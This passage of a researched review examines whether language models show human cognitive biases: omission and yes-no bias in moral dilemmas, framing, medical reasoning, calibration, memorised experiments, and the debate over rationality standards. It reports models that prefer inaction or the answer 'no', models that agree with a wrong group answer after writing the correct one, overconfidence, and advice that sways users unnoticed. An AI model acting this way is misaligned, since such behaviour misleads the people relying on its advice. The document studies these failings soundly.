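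GPT-4o therefore interprets people's choices much as people do, but predicts their gambles poorly. Someone who checks whether its behaviour seems human may be misled, because people expect others to choose rationally. The experiment included no base models, so it doesn't show that tuning caused the models to assume people are rational. Liu and colleagues note that edited books and articles contain fewer mistakes than everyday thinking does, so the assumption could come from the original training text. They didn't ask people to predict others' choices in the same gambles, so it is unknown how closely the models' predictions match people's.

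### Older results that point the other way

Studies of earlier models found that tuning made them more human-like. Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen (2024), in *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like*, compared the original GPT-3 with an instruction-tuned version and a version trained on human feedback. The tasks covered subject-verb agreement, the acceptability of sentences and knowledge of everyday events. The version trained on human feedback gave the most human-like answers, including in its errors, and was less certain where people disagreed more. Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024), in *CogBench*, also credited human feedback training with making models behave more like people.

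The language results are the hardest to reconcile with Psych-201, where the psychology of language was among the areas that tuning harmed most. Task presentation may explain some of the difference. A long transcript gives a base model dozens of examples of the task, from which it can predict what kind of answer comes next. Given only a question, the original GPT-3 may not have identified the task at all, and an erratic answer is neither correct nor a typical human mistake. The same problem may have affected the 2023 bias scores of some base models.

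Tuning has also changed since GPT-3 and now includes reasoning training for many models. The gap in Psych-201 was almost zero for Qwen2, from 2024, and eight times as large for Qwen3.5. Light tuning may have helped models take part in an experiment while making them only slightly less human-like, and heavier tuning for correct answers may have reduced human-likeness more. This is a conjecture, because no study has tested one model on the same transcripts after increasing amounts of tuning.

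Like the earlier matched pairs, these comparisons of base and tuned models leave out the leading commercial models of late 2026. Using published experiments is also risky, because a model's training data may include descriptions of them. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded 30 published moral scenarios. The match between models' and people's ratings fell significantly, though the size of the drop varied between models.

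## Studies with human participants on moral judgement and expectations

Moral dilemmas have no agreed correct answer, so it is hard to call a model's answer right or wrong. Researchers can still give people and models the same dilemmas and check whether either group's answers are inconsistent when the wording changes. Researchers have also studied what people expect from a model and whether those expectations are accurate.

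### Four studies of moral dilemmas

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) began by comparing a representative sample of 285 Americans with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. They used 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to legalise medically assisted suicide, and nine problems that set self-interest against the common good, such as saving water in a drought (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*).

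In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured doing nothing more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. Psychologists call this preference for inaction *omission bias*, and people have it too.

In the other nine problems, the models looked more altruistic than people, but only when the altruistic option was to do nothing. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it did not.

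The second study, with 474 people, varied the wording of the questions. In one example, you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem, and the question is either whether you leave the call to help or whether you stay on it rather than help. Most of the models tended to answer "no" to both versions, so their advice depended on the wording.

The third study, with 491 people, found the same two biases in everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. People's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between "yes" and "no", so they weren't perfectly consistent, but the four models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

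### Why only one of these biases is a contradiction

Anyone who answers "no" to both questions about the call is recommending both staying and leaving, even though the situation, the options and their consequences are the same in both versions. Moral theories differ on whether to stay or leave, but no theory makes the right choice depend on which option the question mentions.

A preference for inaction doesn't have this problem. Many moral theories hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Someone who accepts such a theory might refuse to start a harmful process and also refuse to stop one that is under way, if stopping it would mean harming somebody else. This distinction isn't illogical, though a strict utilitarian, who judges actions only by their consequences, would reject it. The finding that models prefer inaction more than people do is therefore evidence about how closely their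 judgements resemble people's, not about whether those judgements are coherent.

An invented example shows how to separate the two effects. Suppose a model answers "no" 80% of the time when asked whether to leave the call, and 40% of the time when asked whether to stay. This means it chooses to stay 80% of the time under the first wording and 60% under the second. The average, 70%, shows how much it favours staying, and the 20-point gap comes from the wording. A tester who asked only the first question would overestimate the preference for staying.

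### Is chat tuning the source?

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chat-tuned model and Centaur, which Binz and colleagues had trained on records of human choices. Only the chat-tuned model showed strong omission and yes-no biases. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably come from tuning models to be chatbots.

As in other matched pairs, the base model might have looked unbiased only because it answered erratically. Centaur makes this explanation less likely, because it had learned to respond to experiments as people do and still didn't show the biases. But all three versions share one base model, and chat tuning doesn't always produce these biases. In their 2024 preprint, Cheung and colleagues named GPT-4o, also a tuned chat model, as the exception to the "no" bias.

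Maier told Dolan that people's ratings of answers are not enough to detect such biases. This is plausible because raters rank answers to only one prompt at a time.

### Labels, words and positions

The label on an option can change a model's moral answers. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) re-examined an experiment by Kazuhiro Takemoto in which models decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Takemoto used the answers to estimate preferences such as sparing the young over the old.

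Oh and Demberg first reproduced his results for the chat version of Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. They then relabelled the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". The model now either gave an invalid answer or chose "(B)" almost every time, and its estimated preferences almost entirely reversed.

A preference for a letter can look like a moral preference if the options are unevenly arranged. If option B spares the younger group in 60 of 100 scenarios, a model that always picks B will appear to have a mild preference for sparing the young. Oh and Demberg found this kind of imbalance in the original data. When they balanced the data, some models no longer had significant preferences on several dimensions.

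They conclude that earlier claims about models' moral judgements are untenable. The evidence is strong for Llama 2 7B. For the yes-no bias, their objection raises the question of whether models favour refusing, the word "no", or whichever option comes second.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these possibilities in ten newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The experiment used 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million trials, and independently varied the direction of the question, the printed order of the options and their labels. The largest apparent yes-no biases came almost entirely from the word and its position.

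Several of the newest models had the opposite problem. They looked consistent when Huang reversed the question, but they favoured a particular verdict even when neutral labels replaced "yes" and "no". In GPT-5.6 Luna, this verdict bias measured 0.42 without reasoning and 0.22 at the highest reasoning setting tested, while the apparent yes-no bias stayed between −0.07 and −0.09. Only reversing the question would have missed both the verdict bias and its decrease with reasoning.

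Reasoning reduced the apparent bias in some other models, by 0.70 in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.28 in Claude Opus 5. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly eliminated the effect of position but not the effect of the word.

The wording mattered most in dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided, and hardly at all where it clearly favoured one side. A model can therefore show almost no effect of wording on a set of easy dilemmas and still be quite susceptible to it on harder ones.

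Huang also tested a remedy in which models stated their decisions in their own words and other models classified them. Two separate judge models both found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 responses, and they never assigned opposite decisions to the same response. These decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with the models' graded ratings of the same dilemmas. The models thus seem to have fairly stable views on these dilemmas, which a forced "yes" or "no" can distort. However, the dilemmas were familiar and their text was fixed, so the result may not hold when the same story is told differently.

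### Reversing what happens by default

A researcher can test for omission bias by keeping the two outcomes the same and changing which one results from doing nothing. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built 218 pairs of scenarios this way in *OMIT the Action*. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend knows how to end its suffering.

| What happens by default | Question | Result of "no" |
|---|---|---|
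| The friend waits for the driver's word | Will you have your friend euthanize the deer? | The deer goes on suffering |
| The friend will act unless stopped | Will you stop your friend? | The deer dies quickly |

Lee and colleagues count "no" to both questions as omission bias and "yes" to both as action bias. The other two combinations favour the same outcome both times. The table gives the results for seven of their 13 models, with a coin-flipper for comparison.

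| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |
| Coin-flipper | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Most of the models leaned towards inaction, but Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned clearly towards action. In each of the three model families that Lee and colleagues compared, the larger model had less omission bias. In Llama 3.1, for example, the rate fell from 49.1% at 8 billion parameters to 11.0% at 70 billion.

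These rates describe difficult cases. The researchers had GPT-4.1 mini answer each scenario as a follower of each of five moral philosophies, and kept only scenarios in which at least two of the philosophies consistently favoured opposite outcomes. Across the eight models in the main test, the rate of omission bias averaged about 30% on these scenarios and 17% on a random sample from the full pool. This fits Huang's finding that wording matters most when a model is nearly undecided.

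In OMIT, "no" always means inaction, so a model that favours the word "no" gets the same score as one that prefers not to intervene. GPT-4o, the exception to the "no" bias in the 2024 preprint, also has the lowest omission rate of the 13 models. That is only one model, but it is what one would expect if OMIT partly measures a bias towards the word "no". Also asking "Will you let your friend go ahead?", where "yes" means inaction, would separate this bias from a preference for inaction. OMIT also has no human participants, so it can't show whether models prefer inaction more than people do.

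Lee and colleagues tried four prompts to reduce the bias in the eight main models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the average omission rate from 30% to 14%, although the rate of answering "yes" to both questions rose from 6% to 14%. Asking the model to state a moral principle first lowered the average omission rate to 21%, but raised the rate in Llama 3.1 8B from 49% to 90%.

The other two prompts raised the average rate, to 40% when models had to argue against their first answer and to 57% when they had to imagine the situation with the default reversed. Both prompts asked for a tentative answer at the start, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the models used their later reasoning to justify it.

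### Comparisons with doctors

Medicine has more evidence on how professionals themselves answer. Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro for ten biases. According to *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025), they had each model play 500 clinicians with different specialties and experience. Each simulated clinician read two versions of every case, with the same clinical facts but different wording.

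GPT-4 recommended a lung cancer operation in 75% of answers when the prompt gave the survival rate, but in only 12% when it gave the equivalent death rate. This gap of 63 percentage points was larger than the 34-point gap in earlier studies of doctors. Hindsight had a larger effect than framing. GPT-4 judged a treatment inappropriate in 85% of answers when the patient did badly and in none when the patient did well.

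GPT-4 was biased in nine of the ten tests, but it did not neglect base rates, the error that leads to the wrong answer of 80% in the taxi problem. GPT-4 correctly calculated the chance of disease from a screening test in 94% of cases when the disease was common and 93% when it was rare, a task that doctors often get wrong. Gemini showed no framing effect on the cancer question, and some of its other biases ran in the opposite direction from people's.

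The doctors' figures come from separate studies, so small differences between doctors and models mean little. The 500 personas are also variations on one model, not 500 independent participants. Both models are old, and current ones could give different results on a similar test.

A model can have these biases and still diagnose well. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (2024) reports median scores on six difficult cases that had never been publicly released. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview scored 97%, GPT-4 scored 92%, and doctors using their usual resources scored 74%. With only six cases, o1-preview's lead over the doctors was not statistically significant.

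Doctors may revise a diagnosis several times as test results come in. *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* (PCMED Project) describes a 2025 test of this skill by McCoy and colleagues. Each of its 750 questions presents a case, adds a piece of information and asks how it changes the likelihood of a diagnosis or the value of a treatment. *AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success* (ICT&health, 2025) reports McCoy's conclusion that advanced models often misjudge uncertainty, give too much weight to trivial details and fail to update when the patient's information changes.

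In the original trial, which NEJM (2024) summarises, researchers randomly assigned 50 doctors to work on the six diagnostic cases with or without GPT-4. Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, only two points above the median for those without it, even though GPT-4 scored 92% by itself. The doctors may have gained so little because they couldn't tell when GPT-4 was right, but the scores don't show the reason.

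### Predicting where a model will succeed

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people decide which tasks to give a model. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

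People did not revise their estimates for most randomly chosen pairs of questions. For example, people who see a model answer a question about a television comedy don't usually change their view of how well it does arithmetic. BERT, a small language model from 2018, could learn to predict which pairs would change people's minds. People in the survey revised their estimates more often after a wrong answer than after a right one, and BERT's predictions showed the same pattern.

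A more capable model can perform worse in use because of how people generalise about its abilities. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Someone who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem will probably also trust it with single-variable problems, which it can't do.

Suppose there are 100 questions of each type. The user gives the first model only arithmetic, and it gets all 100 right. The user gives the second model all 300 questions, and it gets 200 right, or 67%. The second model produces 100 more correct answers, but also 100 wrong ones. Whether the user is better off with the second model depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

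To allow for this, Vafa and colleagues let a wrong answer cost α times as much as a right answer is worth. Using a model that has a chance b of being right is then worthwhile if b > α(1 − b), or

b > α/(1 + α).

If a mistake loses as much as a correct answer gains, the threshold is 50%. If it loses 99 times as much, the threshold is 99%. The researchers then scored how well people's confidence matched each model's successes and failures, with failures weighted by α and higher scores indicating a better match.

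| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored highest at the first two thresholds and lowest at 99%, but this reversal is small. At a 99% threshold, the score is almost entirely people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong. It was about 0.38 for GPT-4 and 0.39 for Alpaca, so people were overconfident about both models' mistakes to nearly the same degree. The researchers also used BERT's predictions of people's confidence here instead of asking people directly, and sampled only 500 pairs of questions.

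The study's measurements are now mainly of historical interest, because its models date from 2023 and people have had far more experience with assistants since then. But the argument about capability doesn't depend on those models. It applies whenever a model's failures are hard to guess from its successes.

A model's stated confidence could help users judge each answer separately. But tuned models usually overstate their confidence, so a cautious user may still rely on answers that are less likely to be correct than the user requires. Calibration training could therefore make a model more useful to such a user even if it answers no more questions correctly.

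### Who people think wrote the answer

People's opinion of an answer also depends on whether they think a machine wrote it. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) collected answers to 60 moral and non-moral scenarios from 30 people and two older OpenAI models, DaVinci-002 and DaVinci-003. Another 153 people then read the answers, guessed whether each came from a person or a machine, and said whether they agreed with its decision and its reasons.

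Participants identified the source correctly 64% of the time when the machine answers came from DaVinci-002 and 71% when they came from DaVinci-003. On the hardest moral dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley, participants agreed more with the machines' answers than with people's, but they preferred people's answers on non-moral questions.

The pattern changed when Garcia and colleagues sorted the answers by who participants thought had written them. In all three types of scenario, participants agreed less with answers they attributed to a machine, regardless of the actual source. Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias.

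The causation could also run the other way. Participants guessed the source themselves, so some may have disliked an answer first and then attributed it to a machine. They tended to disagree with answers that weighed lives against each other, possibly because they expected machines to reason that way. Telling participants at random that a person or a machine had written each answer would separate the two explanations.

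DaVinci-003, which was trained with human feedback as well as instruction tuning, was the easier of the two models to recognise as a machine. It was also the only one whose answers to the hardest dilemmas people significantly preferred to human answers. Human feedback training may therefore make moral answers more agreeable without making them seem more human, but the two models may also differ in other ways.

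People's agreement with a model's advice is a poor guide to whether the advice is consistent, because someone who asks about the roommate only once cannot know that the opposite wording might have produced the opposite advice. Maier told Dolan that, in another study, people rated models' moral advice as slightly more trustworthy and correct than an expert ethicist's. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* cites research by Krügel and colleagues suggesting that ChatGPT's advice can change users' moral judgements without their noticing. Cheung and colleagues did not test whether the biases they found have this effect.

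## Disputes about the standards and the tests

Long before language models existed, psychologists argued about whether people who break the rules of logic, probability and choice are really irrational. The same arguments apply to models. Two newer ones are that a model may not be a single agent whose answers ought to agree, and that its training data may have included the test items.

### When breaking a rule makes sense

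The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer judges a way of deciding by how well it works in its environment, not by whether the resulting answers agree with one another. He calls this *ecological rationality*. In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) points out that Leonard Savage meant his axioms for subjective expected utility only for "small worlds", where the agent knows every possible state of the world and every consequence of each action. A lottery is a small world, but a product launch isn't, because something nobody thought of may happen. Outside small worlds, a *heuristic*, a simple rule that ignores some of the information, may do better than an attempt to calculate the best option.

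Gigerenzer also blames some famous errors on how the questions are worded. In the Linda problem, "probable" can mean "plausible". When researchers ask instead how many of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers, the error largely disappears. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued in 1983 that people are right to ignore the base rate in the taxi problem, because the usual version gives each colour's share of the city's taxis, which may differ from its share of accidents.

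These objections have less force against many tests of language models, because the tests use small worlds, such as a choice between a sure sum and a gamble with stated odds. Human heuristics also suit human limits of time and memory, so a shortcut that helps a busy shopper isn't necessarily sensible for a program that learned it from text.

Gigerenzer's other argument is that incoherence seems to do people little harm. He and two colleagues found more than 100 studies in which people's preferences were circular, but no evidence in them that anyone had become a money pump. However, a person who keeps losing can stop trading, whereas an automated trader could ask a model the same question thousands of times in fresh sessions. Andrews cites a 2025 paper by Chadwick and colleagues, who observe that Dutch books and money pumps can directly exploit models' incoherent answers.

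### Wording as information

A speaker's choice of words can give the listener information. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a measuring cup with water up to the halfway line. People are more likely to call it half empty if it used to be full. Similarly, describing a treatment as having "an 85% survival rate" suggests that it saves more patients than the alternatives do.

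Suppose doctors quote the survival rate for 80% of better-than-usual treatments and 40% of worse-than-usual ones, and the death rate for the rest. If the two kinds of treatment are equally common, a patient starts with a 50% chance that the treatment is better than usual. By Bayes' rule, the patient should raise that to 67% on hearing the survival rate, or lower it to 25% on hearing the death rate. A language model could have learned this pattern from text.

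This defence doesn't cover the best-known framing test, in which a disease threatens 600 people and the choice is between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. One version of the test describes both options in terms of lives saved, and the other describes both in terms of deaths. McKenzie and colleagues accept that nobody has established why either wording should favour one option. They argue instead that an agent's values may not settle which option is better. If so, it isn't a mistake to choose the sure option under one wording and the gamble under the other.

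Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, used four scenarios of this kind, each worded both ways. Answering without extended reasoning, all six models chose the safe option less often when the text described losses. The models could also read up to four of seven cards with details such as cost and timing. If a model relies on the wording only because it has little other information, the cards should reduce the effect. The table gives the difference between the two wordings, in percentage points.

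| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

GPT-4.1's results fit this explanation, but GPT-4o mini was slightly more sensitive to the wording with four cards than with none. The decreases in sensitivity are also hard to interpret, because most cards contained reasons against the gamble and the prompt's format changed once cards were available.

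Even if neither choice is a mistake, a user has reason to object when the advice depends on whether the question mentions gains or losses. Chandramouli and Gernand make no claim about which option is better, but they cite a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues in which this change of wording altered the type of recommendation in about a third of matched sets of high-stakes prompts, mostly by switching it to or from an uncertain answer. They also cite Ge and colleagues, who tested 20 models on risky choices and found that the reasoning models were not sensitive to gain or loss framing. Models can therefore avoid wording effects of this size, at least when they can calculate and compare the outcomes.

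### Is removing a bias neutral?

*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026) questions two assumptions behind attempts to remove biases: that cognitive biases do people no good, and that a model without them is neutral. Suppose a self-driving car is heading for three pedestrians and could swerve to hit one instead. A car with a bias towards inaction will drive straight on. Correcting the bias requires someone to decide when the car should swerve, which is a moral judgement.

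According to Dentella and colleagues, developers could either try to remove all cognitive biases for the sake of consistency or keep those that work well in practice. The second approach requires someone to decide what counts as working well, and the answer may differ between cultures, age groups and situations.

Correcting an inconsistency involves a choice, but that doesn't justify leaving it uncorrected. If a model gives both rain and dry weather a 60% chance, coherence requires lowering at least one number but doesn't determine which. Someone who rejects probabilities for single events could decline to give a number, and someone with vague beliefs could give a range, but neither view supports giving an event and its opposite 60% each. Similarly, an adviser whose values are too unsettled to rank leaving a call against staying on it should say so rather than answer "no" to both.

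Other errors are even harder to defend as a matter of values. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) tested simple numerical comparisons where the correct answer was "more", "less" or "equal", and found that the wording of the question pushed models towards particular wrong answers. In tests by Cho and Koshiyama, models' probabilities often moved against increasingly strong evidence, which is also hard to defend if the testers graded the evidence correctly.

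### Rivals to expected utility

In the certainty effect, people prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, but prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. The economist Maurice Allais described such reversals in 1953, and the usual diagnosis is that they violate the independence axiom. Helzner (2026) points out in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* that another diagnosis is possible, because a theory Levi published in 1986 permits the reversal.

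Expected utility theory requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or value them equally. Levi drops this requirement and allows an agent's probabilities and utilities to be indeterminate. Suppose an agent hasn't settled how much $4,000 is worth to it compared with $3,000, and accepts any ratio of utilities from 1.1 to 1.4. In both pairs, the $4,000 gamble is better if the ratio is above 1.25, and the $3,000 option is better if it is below. Because the agent accepts ratios on both sides of 1.25, it may choose either option in each pair.

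The agent could break these deadlocks by comparing the worst outcomes. This favours the certain $3,000 in the second pair but doesn't decide between the gambles in the first, since both can pay nothing. The agent can then take the $4,000 gamble in the first pair without violating independence, because adding the same chance of nothing to both options never reversed a preference. On this view, even the large certainty effect in DaVinci-003 need not be irrational.

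A tester can check the limits of this defence. McKenzie and colleagues note that a slight improvement to one option ends exact indifference but can leave a missing preference unresolved. An agent with unsettled utilities might therefore still choose either option if the certain sum rose to $3,050. But if it rose to $4,000, it would be better than an 80% chance of $4,000 under every acceptable utility function, and choosing the gamble would be a mistake under Levi's theory too.

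Incomparable options also complicate tests of completeness. Tak and colleagues counted a violation when a model changed its answer after the options swapped places, but an agent with no preference between the options could do this without being irrational. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) instead measured how much of a model's probability fell on the permitted labels, which was over 99.9% for most models. A model could score this high without having a preference, because the measure only tests how reliably it names one of the options.

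The same paper found that some models favoured one position even when two portfolios were identical. This does not change the payoff, but models with severe position bias also showed the largest violations of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which can affect what a user receives.

Another alternative, *maxmin expected utility*, allows the choices that Daniel Ellsberg made famous. The agent considers several possible probabilities and judges each option by the least favourable one. Suppose an urn of 50 balls holds between 20 and 30 red ones, and the rest are black. The lowest chance of winning is 40% whether the agent bets on red or on black, so for both bets it prefers an urn with exactly 25 balls of each colour. Subjective expected utility rules out preferring the second urn for both bets. Andrews notes that some people might want this kind of caution in a system that faces real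 uncertainty.

Helzner's response to such disputes is to name a standard and measure how closely choices follow it, without claiming that it is the only correct one. His measure is a number α in the formula

P(choosing option r) = exp(α × expected utility of r) / Σ exp(α × expected utility of each option).

At α = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as α grows it picks the best option more reliably. When two options differ by 0.1 in expected utility, an agent with an α of 20 picks the better one 88% of the time. Helzner tried the method on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using insurance claims and bets on urns, and varied each model's randomness setting. The method detected a structured effect on α in two of the four combinations of model and task. He does not use the results to rank the models. The method needs a single value for every option, so it can't measure conformity to Levi's theory.

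### Should separate conversations agree?

Rules of consistency apply to one agent at a time, so two people can give different probabilities without either being incoherent. A language model may be more like many people than one. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) traces this idea to Andreas, who argued in 2022 that a prompt makes a model imitate a particular kind of writer, and to Shanahan and colleagues, who in 2023 described conversation with a model as role-play.

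Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, suggest that people work in a similar way. In their theory, a person acts by predicting what someone like them would do in the situation. Comparing expected consequences is just one learned custom, common among economists and engineers. A prompt to maximise profit would bring out that custom, while a prompt about a family quarrel might bring out a different one.

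If so, a model that answers differently as an economist and as a nurse hasn't contradicted itself, which is why Andrews would test consistency within one fixed role. But a change of role can't explain inconsistency when the role stays the same. *PICon* (2026) repeated its introductory questions to systems with assigned personas in a new session. DeepPersona's average consistency score was 0.92, compared with 0.55 for Character.ai and 0.31 for a system called Consistent LLM. Like the other two, DeepPersona had no access to the earlier conversation, so separate sessions don't make inconsistency inevitable.

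Most users don't assign an assistant a role, and its maker offers it as one product. Suppose a doctor asks the assistant how likely a patient is to have an infection and it answers 30%, but a colleague enters the same details in another conversation and gets 50%. The inconsistency could affect the patient's care even though the answers came from separate conversations.

An assistant could harmlessly suggest two different holidays. But it seems reasonable to expect it to give the same probabilities and factual claims whenever it has the same evidence, and to warn the user when its advice could easily have been the opposite. GPT-OSS-120B did not meet this standard when it answered related questions about a stock separately.

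### Memorised experiments

A model may also know a famous experiment and its usual result. Bose tested this in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) by running classic experiments in four versions. The task was either the textbook one or a new one with the same structure, and the prompt either named the experiment or presented it as routine work.

One experiment was Solomon Asch's conformity test, in which a participant judges the length of a line after several people working for the experimenter have all given the same wrong answer. The table shows results for GPT-OSS-120B. Conformity is how often the model gave the group's answer when the group was wrong. Framing is the difference in how often the model chose the sure option. An anchoring score of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and 1 means the estimate followed it completely. Sunk cost is the extra willingness to continue a project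 because of money already spent.

| Experiment | Textbook, not named | Textbook, named | New, not named | New, named | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% | about 37% |
| Framing | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 | about 0.50 |
| Anchoring | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.01 | about 0.49 |
| Sunk cost | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | about 0.35 |

The conformity and framing effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. In some conformity trials, the model wrote the correct answer but then agreed with the group. A test that a model recognises may therefore measure its knowledge of psychology.

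Memory of one textbook result can't explain why framing had a larger effect in the new scenario. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) treats such differences between scenarios as proof that models aren't simply repeating memorised experiments. But Bose's results could also arise if a model has learned how framing experiments generally turn out and applies that pattern more strongly in some scenarios than in others.

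The anchoring results have a different explanation. The anchor had no effect when the model could answer the question without it. When the question was about an invented product, the anchor was the only information available, and Bose accepts that relying on it may be rational.

The clearest sign of memorisation came from Llama 3.3 70B. When the prompt named the conformity experiment and described the model as warm and cooperative, Llama followed the group in 46.2% of textbook trials but only 3.8% of new ones. The new task was also harder for some models, which complicates the comparison. Bose tested only GPT-OSS-120B in the experiments other than conformity, and each experiment had just one textbook scenario and one new one.

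Memorisation can't account for every framing effect. The models in Chandramouli and Gernand's study showed large effects without being told the name of the experiment, and only one of the four topics was the famous disease problem. Memorisation can also make a model look more rational than it is. GPT-3, for example, solved the four-card problem but failed when the cards were reordered.

### Advising people and simulating them

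A language model used as an adviser should avoid common human errors, but one that stands in for survey respondents should reproduce them. Tak and colleagues point to this conflict with human-like emotional biases, which may be useful in a simulation but dangerous in a system that makes decisions.

*Behavioral Economics of AI*, a working paper from January 2026, found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, while advanced large models often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs. This combination may suit a model that gives advice, since a human-like preference need not be a mistake. It would be less suitable for simulating people, whose beliefs are often wrong.

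Asking a model to play a certain kind of person doesn't reliably solve the problem. When Bose's prompt named the framing experiment and described GPT-OSS-120B as sceptical and comfortable with disagreement, the textbook framing effect changed from 0.62 to −0.32. A market researcher who used this description to simulate sceptical customers could conclude that such customers respond to framing in the opposite direction from other people.

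For an adviser, some findings depend on which standard the tester chooses, and others don't.

| Behaviour | Error under | Acceptable under |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing $3,000 for certain over an 80% chance of $4,000 | Maximising average winnings | Expected utility, for a cautious agent |
| Making that choice and also preferring a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000 | Expected utility | Levi's theory |
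| Preferring the known urn for bets on both colours | Subjective expected utility | Maxmin expected utility |
| Switching between a sure option and a gamble when the wording changes from gains to losses | Expected utility, unless the options are exactly equal | Theories that allow incomplete preferences |
| Giving an event and its opposite a 60% chance each | Probability theory | None of these theories |
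| Giving the wrong answer about which of two numbers is larger | Arithmetic | None of these theories |

Overconfidence is also an error in an adviser, whichever theory of choice the tester prefers. But in a simulation, overconfidence and even the last two errors in the table could be correct if the people being simulated make the same errors.
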